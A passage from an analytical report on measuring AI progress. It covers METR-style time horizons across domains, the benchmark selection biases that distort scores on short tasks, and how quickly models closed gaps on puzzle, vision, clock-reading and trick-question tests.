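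Many of the human times are rough. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from a set of mathematics contest problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, he used his typical times from preparing for job interviews, of 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. METR asks readers to treat the result for any single benchmark as noisy.

| Domain | Main benchmarks | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
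|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics, science questions | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | not meaningful | – |

METR calculated the driving figure differently, by taking Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars go before the driver has to take over and converting those distances into minutes at assumed speeds. If a car runs for k minutes on average between failures, and failures occur at a constant rate, it has an even chance of getting through k × ln 2 minutes, the same half-life as in Ord's model. The data may overstate the system's reliability, since owners may switch it on only where they expect it to work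 well. They also cover only one company's product, and METR thinks that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains.

Newer estimates exist for a few domains, mostly ones where software can check the answer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits METR's curve to a collection of mathematics problems that people solve by programming. It treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the human baseline and the kind of task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated horizons for cybersecurity tasks. It capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, although it found in another experiment that agents would probably still improve beyond 100 million. Its longer horizons are based on only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings.

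### A horizon for ActiveVision

The same shortcut yields the rough horizons given earlier for ActiveVision's picture questions. Without the guessing term, solving the formula for the horizon gives

h = t × 2^(ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

GPT-5.5 without tools correctly answered 10.6% of these 34-second questions. The logarithm of its odds is −2.13, and dividing that by a slope of 0.6 gives −3.55. Its horizon is therefore 3.55 doublings shorter than the questions, or about three seconds. The Claude Fable 5 agent correctly answered 50.6%, so its odds are almost even and its horizon is about 35 seconds.

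GPT-5.5's figure is less reliable than the agent's. METR warns that its shortcut can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the tasks' typical length. With a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.6, GPT-5.5's horizon would be a quarter of a second, and with a slope of 1 it would be about eight seconds. The agent's horizon would stay at 35 or 36 seconds, because an agent that passes half of a set of similar tasks has a horizon close to their length whatever the slope.

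Both figures are only illustrative, because ActiveVision's questions are too similar in length to show whether longer ones are harder. A single horizon also hides differences between tasks. The three-second figure is an average over counting, comparing and tracing, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 can trace a rope for three seconds.

### When length does not predict success

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the agent, so METR tests this wherever it has enough data. If more than half of the models on a benchmark have a slope below 0.25, METR leaves the benchmark out of its main analysis. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at a slope of 0.6.

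On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell only slowly as the videos got longer. It answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths for the two groups are one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.14. METR extrapolated the decline and calculated that accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, a time horizon that does not usefully describe the model's ability.

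METR checked whether long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage by running GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that a question depends on. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The length of a video is not the time a person needs to answer a question about it, since people can skip through the recording. METR could not find human times for these benchmarks. The results therefore show that video length, a convenient substitute for human time, fails, but they do not show whether human time would also fail.

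A similar problem arose with a software benchmark, SWE-Lancer, which consists of real freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how many hours it takes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly correlated with price. METR found this surprising because the jobs resemble the tasks in other software benchmarks. Six months later, Kwa wrote that he still couldn't explain it.

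The slope can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time predicted GPT-4 Turbo's results quite well but was only weakly related to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly. METR omitted such cases as well. Its finding of exponential growth in every domain therefore covers only benchmarks that passed the slope test or lacked the data for it. The finding can't show on its own that longer tasks are harder in every domain.

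METR couldn't run the test on some benchmarks, including OSWorld, because it had only total scores for them. The contrast between software and computer use, the study's best-known result, therefore depends on an assumed slope. METR put task-level results for OSWorld and a few similar benchmarks first on its list of future experiments.

The slope for computer use can now also be estimated roughly from two benchmarks. METR notes that two are enough if they cover the same domain, although their tasks may differ in more than length. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in the repaired version of OSWorld, which take about 155 seconds after METR's correction, and 20.6% of those in *OSWORLD 2.0*, which take a median of 1.6 hours. From the first benchmark to the second, task length doubles 5.2 times and the log-odds of success fall by 2.97, which gives a slope of 0.57 and a horizon of about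 19 minutes.

That slope is almost the same as for software. The estimate treats all tasks in a benchmark as if they had the same length, and the newer tasks are harder in other ways, including stricter requirements for success. Those differences may explain part of the decline, so the true slope could be lower. Still, the estimate and the fall in success within OSWorld 2.0 suggest that length does predict difficulty in computer use.

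With the same slope, the best score of early 2025, 41.4%, corresponds to a horizon of 1.7 minutes. By mid-2026 the computer-use horizon had grown about elevenfold to 19 minutes, doubling every four to five months. METR had wondered whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Computer use seems to have done neither, because its horizon has grown but is still about 40 times shorter than the 12 hours that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, reached on software.

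### A flat curve across ordinary jobs

The best evidence that the time a task takes people can fail to predict how hard it is for AI comes from office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models write answers to more than 6,000 tasks with a substantial text component, drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks. Workers with experience of each task estimated how long it takes a person and rated the answers, more than 60,000 times in all. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

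Models succeeded 60% of the time on average, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Per doubling of length, the unit METR uses, the slope is 0.08, about a third of METR's cut-off. Fitting each model separately did not produce systematically steeper curves. Mertens and colleagues also grouped the tasks by type of job and found slopes indistinguishable from zero in about half of the groups.

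A curve this flat makes the time horizon almost meaningless. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%. With a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length, that rise moves the 50% time horizon from 48 hours to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The 80% horizon never rose above about five minutes over the same period. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason.

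This result supports the claim that ranking tasks by how long they take people doesn't rank them by difficulty for AI, but the contrast with METR's results isn't one between software and other work. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase in task time, hardly steeper than the average. When Mertens and colleagues fitted Kwa and colleagues' data, they got a slope of 1.08, which fell only to 0.99 when they left out the shortest tasks. They suspect that the kind of task explains the difference. METR's tasks have definite answers, such as finding a particular bug, while workers judged open-ended writing and advice.

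Another possible explanation is that the models did less than the full job. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the instructions asked for no more than 700 words. Workers may have included the time it takes to gather that information in their estimates, while the models only had to write the last part. If this reduced the work more for long tasks than for short ones, the curve would look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues calculate that workers' time estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data, which they consider implausible.

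The study excludes purely physical work and tasks that involve opening files or using a program, so it provides no direct evidence about tasks involving ropes, car parks or pop-ups. Testing whether length matters for those tasks would require picture or video tasks of many lengths, with human completion times and AI results for each one.

### Whether the level matters

In 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour on software, Epoch AI noted in an essay that people still wrote their own emails, though most take less than an hour. Epoch gave three reasons: horizons vary greatly between domains, many tasks need a success rate much higher than 50%, and real tasks depend on context. An AI model asked to answer an email about a job may write well but not know whether the user wants the job or is free on Thursday. Answering an email can therefore be a short, easy task for a person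 that a model can't do, even with no failure of perception.

As an extreme example of domain dependence, the essay cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu. If METR had measured time horizons on chess instead of software, AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and today's would have horizons of decades. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Still, some researchers once saw chess as a good proxy for general intelligence, though the programs that mastered it could do nothing else.

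*The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic doubt about whether time measures difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Digging a canal, factoring a huge number and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult in different ways, and the author sees no reason to expect one unit to measure them all.

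This is a good reason not to compare single achievements in different fields. METR's method, however, requires only that average success fall as tasks get longer within a domain, and software meets that condition. The objection does apply to comparisons between domains, because two minutes of clicking and two minutes of programming are equal as amounts of human work but not necessarily in difficulty. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa defines the horizon in terms of human work, as the amount of continuous human labour that an AI can replace half the time.

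A commenter on the LessWrong essay compared METR's trend to scaling laws, which describe a regular relationship between the resources used to train a model and its performance. People rely on these laws without a theory of why they hold. The essay's author had already conceded that a measure can predict something without capturing anything fundamental, but thought the case for METR's measure was weak. Another commenter counted METR's cross-domain study as evidence against the essay's main objection, "but only a little".

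Kwa answers that the growth rate matters more than any particular model's horizon. In his note, he says the most important results are the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date, around 2030, when the trend reaches a month of work. He wrote that he didn't know whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes no difference to the trend whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds. Epoch AI's essay also emphasizes the doubling time.

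The argument works well where horizons in two domains grow at the same rate, because a constant ratio between them then means a constant delay. A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would be 21 to 27 months behind software, in line with METR's estimate of about two years. Someone forecasting when AI will be able to do office work on a screen could shift the software trend later by that much.

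The argument fails when growth rates differ. Tesla's system takes 20 months to double its horizon. A domain with a four-month doubling time doubles five times in that period, so the ratio between the two horizons grows sixteenfold. Nobody has measured how fast horizons grow for tracing and counting in crowded pictures. METR makes a related point about its own study, in which OSWorld was nearly the only source of short horizons. Predicting when AI will automate a whole job requires knowing how fast the slowest skills improve, and the benchmarks mostly cover skills that AI is relatively good at.

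### One axis or several

Across the benchmarks that Epoch AI follows, models with long time horizons also tend to do better on unrelated tests, which is evidence that the time horizon tracks more than a narrow ability. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

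Much of this agreement comes from comparing old and new models. Epoch AI's data includes METR horizons for models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years therefore tend to show higher correlations. These figures are good evidence that abilities have risen together over time, but weaker evidence that a model with a longer horizon than its contemporaries will also be better at everything else.

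Factor analysis and principal component analysis are related methods for estimating how many separate dimensions are needed to describe a table of scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the best sum that is independent of the first, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it looks like general ability.

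The second component partly separates vision from agentic work. Its largest positive weights are on tests in which a model acts over many steps, including TheAgentCompany's simulated office (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). The negative weights are on Video-MME (−0.35), a visual physics test called VPCT (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The component is called "Claudiness" because Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored highest on it and OpenAI's models lowest.

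This separation is weak. The component is barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce, and all the later components look like noise. Advanced mathematics also falls on the same side as vision, while OSWorld, where agents work from screenshots, falls on the other, so the component isn't purely a contrast between seeing and acting. A similar difference appears in newer models. On the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that require visual and spatial precision, GPT-5.5 earned 51.2% partial credit and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9%. On the six tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user something, Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%.

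Other analyses find an even more dominant first factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines economic benchmarks for leading models and finds that the first factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it accounts for 75% across 156 models on ten common benchmarks. Both retain a single factor, and the second paper also concludes that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced a method of combining benchmarks into one capability score. It finds that the score predicts results well, but that some models are better in one domain and worse in another than the score implies.

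None of these analyses can rule out a separate visual ability that all current models lack. Factor analysis relies on differences between models' scores, and the six models tested on ActiveVision without tools all scored between 2% and 11%. A test that nearly every model fails contributes almost nothing to the factors, even if the skill it measures is important. Including people would change the result, because an ordinary person would rank above every model on ActiveVision and below most of them on graduate-level science questions, and no single factor can produce both rankings.

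In its article on Claudiness, Epoch AI describes two possible causes of a dominant factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it helps everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But in the deep world, progress on software should eventually carry over to following a rope through a tangle, while in the contingent world, models would get better at that only if someone trained them to do it.

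Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this view, although such training might generalise well too. A better test would be whether scores on a new and unusual benchmark follow general capability. But outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. The text questions in Blind-Spots-Bench come close to such a test, and scores on them tended to follow a general index.

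## Whether the failed tasks are a fair sample

Blind-Spots-Bench came from students' search for questions that chatbots got wrong. A low score on such a collection partly reflects how people chose the questions, and may reveal little about how often models fail short tasks in general. In its comparison of domains, METR lists visual puzzles, including ZeroBench and ARC-AGI, as candidates for a future estimate, but warns that some were designed to be harder for AI than for people, and that they may not represent economically valuable work.

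The warning is that choosing tasks because they are difficult for AI distorts the score, and that tasks chosen this way may have little to do with work anyone would pay for.

### What filtering does to a score

A benchmark built only from tasks that a model failed exaggerates both the model's weakness and its successor's progress. Suppose a model fails 2% of all short tasks, and someone tries 10,000 of them and publishes the 200 that the model fails as a benchmark. The model scores zero on it, although its true success rate is 98%. If its successor fails only 100 of those tasks and none of the other 9,800, the true success rate rises by one point to 99%, but the benchmark score rises from zero to 50%.

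The model also scores zero only if it fails the same tasks every time. If it always fails 1% of tasks and fails a random 1% of the others, it still fails about 2% overall. But about half of the tasks in the benchmark would then be random failures, and the same model would score 49% on a second attempt.

Something similar seems to have happened with Blind-Spots-Bench. Santelmo and colleagues removed any of the students' questions that models solved easily. Yet GPT-5, which was already available when the students collected the questions, later answered 71% of the text questions correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 60%. On the picture questions, they scored only 38% and 36%. Chance isn't the only possible explanation, because the students may have used weaker versions of the chatbots. Either way, one failed conversation was poor evidence that the best models of the time couldn't answer a text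 question.

Filtering also collects faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of the 10,000 tasks, a model that answers those 100 correctly will appear to fail them. It will also fail about 198 of the sound tasks, so about a third of the benchmark built from its apparent failures will be faulty. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a related effect in experiments with 18 language models. Removing the questions that were easy for one model left a larger share on which human annotators disagreed. It also lowered the scores of models built on the same base as the filtering model far more than those of other models, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter.

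Readers can correct for the distortion from collecting only failures if a benchmark's makers report how many tasks they tried. For example, 200 failures in 10,000 attempts is a failure rate of 2%. Blind-Spots-Bench has no such total, because each student submitted five failures without a count of the questions the chatbots answered correctly.

### How the tests chose their questions

The tests of short tasks differ a great deal in how far they depend on this kind of filter.

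| Test | Basis for choosing the questions | Role of model results | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-Spots-Bench | Students' examples of chatbot failures | Decisive | Unknown |
| HumanSightBench | Questions that three people each answered correctly | Removal of questions that models answered reliably | 100% by design |
| ActiveVision | A theory of which visual skills models lack | None for individual pictures | 96.1% |
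| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Agreement among human reviewers | None described | 93.1% |
| ShellBench | Common requests to AI assistants | Part of a review of difficulty and fairness | Unknown |

The worked example applies most directly to the first two rows. It applies less to ActiveVision, because Zhang and colleagues chose its tasks from research on human vision and took a fixed number of pictures from each of their programs. The low scores therefore don't come from keeping the pictures that models failed, and a fresh batch from the same programs should give much the same result.

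The test's designers did, however, choose the kind of picture and how many objects, crossings and decoys it contains. They picked pictures that are hard to put into words because they expected models to do badly on them, and they note that future versions may need harder tasks as models get better at describing images. A test that its designers make harder whenever models catch up will keep showing a gap, even if models can do almost every visual task people encounter.

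ActiveVision therefore measures how often models fail within one class of tasks, but not how common that class is. The failure rate on all short tasks, F, depends on both:

F = w · f + (1 − w) · g

Here w is the class's share of all short tasks, f is the failure rate within the class, and g is the failure rate on all other short tasks. This example uses 90% for f, roughly the best model's failure rate without tools, and 0.2% for g, as METR's curve implies. If one short task in a thousand belongs to the class, the overall failure rate F is about 0.3%. If one in ten does, F is about 9%. ActiveVision provides the estimate of f, and the disagreement over whether its tasks matter in practice is about the size of w.

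Guo and colleagues filtered Humanity's Sixth Sense by human review. Most of the questions they removed were ones whose answer the picture already showed or on which reviewers couldn't agree. This filter affects the comparison even though it doesn't select for questions that models fail. Removing disputed questions pushes the human score towards 100%, and removing those that need only a careful look may take away some that models would have answered well. The 40-point gap therefore applies to undisputed questions that require an inference, a narrower category than everyday looking. The human participants didn't find all of these questions easy. They were unsure about 63 of the 522 but still got 85.7% of those right.

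ShellBench starts closest to ordinary use. Koc and colleagues grouped about 10.5 million requests by similarity and took the 250 largest groups. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 233 of them coherent and wrote a typical scenario for each. The later steps made the tasks less like real use. Developers created the emails, files and applications, and some added phishing messages or outdated records. Each task then went through an automated review of its difficulty and fairness, based partly on attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The topics are therefore common, but nobody knows how often a real request involves as many traps.

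### Tools, grading and human participants

ActiveVision and Blind-Spots-Bench barred tools in their main tests. ActiveVision's human participants also worked unaided, so its main test fairly compares what people and models can see, but the runs with tools are the ones to compare with time horizons. Reasoning effort also differed, with Santelmo and colleagues running models at medium effort where they could and Zhang and colleagues reporting each model's result at its highest setting.

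Strict scoring matters more when a task has many requirements. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, 71.5% of the questions have only one required point, while a typical ShellBench task has seven or eight requirements. In ShellBench's restaurant task, an answer that picked the right place but didn't name the right files got the same grade as one that recommended a closed restaurant. This scoring is fair if people face it too, as they did in ActiveVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense. On ShellBench, many people would probably also forget to name the files.

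AI graders also make errors. Santelmo and colleagues used one that agreed with people on 96.6% of text answers and 90.9% of generated images. ShellBench's grader agreed with people on 89.9% of 278 individual decisions. Errors of this size can't explain a 40-point gap, but they would matter a great deal when testing whether an agent really succeeds 99.8% of the time.

ShellBench's judge marks about 6% of safety requirements as failed. If people would overturn the same share of these verdicts as they did in the small sample they regraded, about 2.5% of all the judge's safety decisions wrongly count against the agent. With about four safety requirements per task, an agent that did everything right would still fail roughly one task in ten. That estimate is very uncertain, but it shows why ShellBench can't measure near-perfect reliability.

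The human data in these comparisons are also limited. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within a demographically narrow group of annotators doesn't make a judgment universal. ActiveVision had three participants, which is enough to show that the rope and maze pictures are solvable, but not how an average adult would score.

### Selection in METR's own tasks

METR's suite is not a random sample either. Kwa writes in his January 2026 note for METR that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but he accepts that there may be selection bias.

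Leaving out tasks that models can already do lowers the first scores, as in the worked example, and leaving out tasks that will remain too hard for many years makes later progress look faster. Suppose that AI becomes able to do half of the tasks in some field within two years and the other half in ten. A suite made up of the first half would go from 0% to 100% in two years, while the share of the field's tasks that AI can do would rise only to 50%. METR has a similar concern about the benchmarks in its cross-domain study, since their developers may have picked domains that were about to see progress.

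Automatic grading probably makes the horizons longer, because AI companies can train models on any task that software can grade. They do this extensively with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when a program confirms its answer. METR would therefore need tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, and Kwa calls that hard. According to the cross-domain study, benchmarks are also likely to be easier for models than real tasks in the same field.

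But models also fail some tasks that are easy to grade, such as ActiveVision's puzzles, which programs can generate in any number with known answers. Companies may not have trained models on such pictures, in which case scores could rise quickly once they do. If models improved little even with that training, the weakness would be more fundamental.

Selection affects the short end of METR's curve most. Kwa considers the tasks under a minute lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K's school math problems. METR included them because the uncertainty ranges would otherwise be very wide. Kwa thinks they are good enough for measuring the long-run trend, but the prediction of 99.8% success on a 34-second task depends heavily on them. They are no more representative of short tasks than ActiveVision's pictures, because METR chose skills central to programming and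 Zhang and colleagues chose skills they expected models to lack.

The choice of domain also matters far more than most of METR's other decisions. For example, averaging human times differently would lengthen the measured tasks by about 25%, which is tiny compared with the gap between software and computer use.

### What a representative sample would need

Drawing a fair sample of short tasks requires deciding what counts as one task and how much weight to give each. People recognise a colleague, find the milk in a fridge and step around a puddle without thinking of these as tasks. If every such act counted equally, the sample would be mostly seeing and moving. Weighting by wages would favour steps inside paid work, such as checking a total or finding the right form. The same agent could have very different failure rates on these two samples, and neither sample would be wrong.

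The nearest attempt based on occupational data is the study of office work by Mertens and colleagues. Their catalogue of job tasks covers nearly all US occupations, but they kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. This favours work that suits AI, which is close to the opposite of selecting tasks that AI fails.

The catalogue also contains few short tasks. Most take people between one and ten hours, and only about 1% take less than six minutes. For a six-minute task, the fitted curve gives the leading models of mid-2024 a success rate of only 67%. Those models are old, but nobody chose these tasks for being hard for AI.

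Usage logs contain more short requests, but they record only what people already bring to an AI assistant. Few drivers photograph a parking space and ask whether their car will fit, so the logs would miss that task however often drivers face it. Mertens and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Appel and colleagues and by Tomlinson and colleagues, that match AI conversations to the same job catalogue, but those studies describe usage patterns, not how often the AI succeeds. ShellBench's requests come from people who agreed to share them for research. Koc and colleagues can't release even summary statistics because of privacy concerns, so other researchers can't use the requests to estimate how common each kind is.

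Researchers might get a better sample by starting from what people do, for example by recording a cross-section of workers and picking moments at random. They would then have to turn each moment into a task an agent can attempt, without removing the parts that are hard to reproduce or grade.

The sample would also have to be large and contain almost no faulty tasks. In the note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even if an agent passed all 300, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

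## How long failures on short tasks have lasted

One generation of models may fail a task that the next can do. Agents first scored 12% on OSWorld and overtook the students within about two years, and the score of OpenAI's models on Humanity's Sixth Sense rose 24 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Five other tests, all made up of tasks meant to be easier for people than for models, also have at least two dated scores, so we can estimate how quickly their gaps closed.

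### Grid puzzles

ARC Prize is a foundation that builds tests of abstract reasoning. In its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rules that turn the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies them to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that volunteers took a median of 2.2 minutes per solved task. Times vary by puzzle, and *Think Fast* (2026) puts the 10th percentile at about a minute and a half and the 90th at 20 minutes.

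OpenAI's o3 scored no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize tested it in spring 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. On METR's software tasks, o3 had a horizon of about two hours, which, with a slope of 0.6, predicts 97% success on tasks of 2.2 minutes. The low ARC-AGI-2 score was as stark a counterexample as ActiveVision is now, but such low scores lasted little more than a year. By July 2026, the top score on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* was 92.5%. ARC Prize measured both scores, so they should be comparable.

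The human rate is less clear. ARC Prize lists people at 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues from the test's technical paper that the average person scores about 53%. If so, the best models passed the average person some time before July.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple games on a 64×64 grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by trying things. *Schema* (2026) explains that 25 of the games are public, while ARC Prize keeps 55 for its own evaluations and another 55 for a competition.

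The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. An agent can therefore complete some levels and still have a total near zero.

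Successful human attempts at these games took a median of 8.1 minutes, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which is long for a short task. The games also aren't easy for everyone. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and people finished the game in 145 of them (42%). ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one.

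The best score at launch was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In April, ARC Prize made the scoring slightly more lenient by changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median player, and the revised paper gives a best launch score of 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only what it writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context-management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations to fit in the context window.

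| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns use the same model, so what Astra mainly lacked under the Standard harness was access to its own earlier work. Once it has that access, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. Even with reasoning turned off, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. This gain probably came from keeping the record of earlier play, since there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting.

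Which score is fairer depends on the purpose. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the human players kept their memories from one move to the next. A time horizon also measures a whole agent, including its harness, so the 99.9% score is better to compare with Astra's results on software. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

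ARC Prize's comparison covers only Astra, so it doesn't show that the earlier models also failed mainly because of their harness. The Decoder reports that researchers had previously built a harness by hand for Claude Opus 4.6, which then scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness supplied a strategy for one game, while Astra's adapter contains nothing about any game and worked on games that ARC Prize has never released.

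Better memory doesn't fix every failure on short tasks. ActiveVision's agents misread pictures even though they could look at them any number of times, and several models in VisGym did worse when they could see their full history. Astra did well at the games partly by turning them into symbols. Its notes used a compact code of its own to record objects, coordinates and planned moves. Unlike a photograph of tangled rope, a grid of coloured cells can be written out in full as numbers.

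### Children's puzzles, clocks and trick questions

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to the rope problem. Its 388 picture questions are of the kind found in children's books and tests of visual development, and include following a line through a tangle, counting the blocks in a stack, and matching a figure to its shadow. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%. On a set of 20 questions, most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. The children had one 45-minute lesson to answer that set, or a little over two minutes per question. The paper doesn't report how long the adults took.

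By July, scores on BabyVision were far higher. ProPakistani reproduces a table from the launch of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 81.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. These models could run Python, while Chen and colleagues tested theirs without tools. Tools made a large difference on ActiveVision, so some of the rise on BabyVision must come from access to tools. The table is also Moonshot's own, and some of the company's researchers helped create BabyVision.

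Models' failure to read clocks with hands has lasted longer. ClockBench asks 720 questions about 180 clocks. The model has to tell the time or notice that the hands show an impossible one, then add or subtract time, turn a hand by some angle, or convert the time to another zone. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, five people got 89.1% right and the best of 11 models got 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, April 2026) reported 50.6% for GPT-5.4, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks, came last.

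ClockBench's own leaderboard, *Clock Bench*, was apparently out of date by then, because its top score in May was still 39.4%, for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. But it also lists GPT-5 Chat, which OpenAI had released before the test existed, at 32.8%, so part of the apparent progress since the launch comes from testing more models or from changes to the test. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored only 11.1%, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to help with clocks.

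SimpleBench has the longest record of the five. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions in plain text, most of which its author keeps private. In one published example, a man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times to inspect it, and counts the vegetables that remain on top. The answer is zero. In September 2024, the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 27%, according to Philip L's *No, LLMs still can't reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025, and Claude Fable reached 81.9% less than a year later, according to SimpleBench.

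Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. If each answered 25 questions, as Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) states, chance alone makes that average uncertain by about five points either way, so a model at 81.9% can't be reliably distinguished from people. Tabbit also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in September 2026, but marks the figure as unverified. The reported human average was higher in 2024, when Philip L gave 92% for the first few people to try the test.

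| Test | Human rate | First best score | Later best score | Time between | Problem in comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% for a panel, perhaps 53% for one person | up to 3% | 92.5% | 14 months | Uncertain human rate |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% for a panel | 0.5% | 62.7% | 5 months | 99.9% with another harness |
| BabyVision | 94.1% | 49.7% | 90.5% | 6 months | Python in the later test only |
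| ClockBench | about 90% | 13.3% | 50.6% | 7 months | More models in the later test |
| SimpleBench | 83.7% | 27% | 81.9% | about 2 years | Lower human rate than at first |

### Temporary gaps or a moving gap

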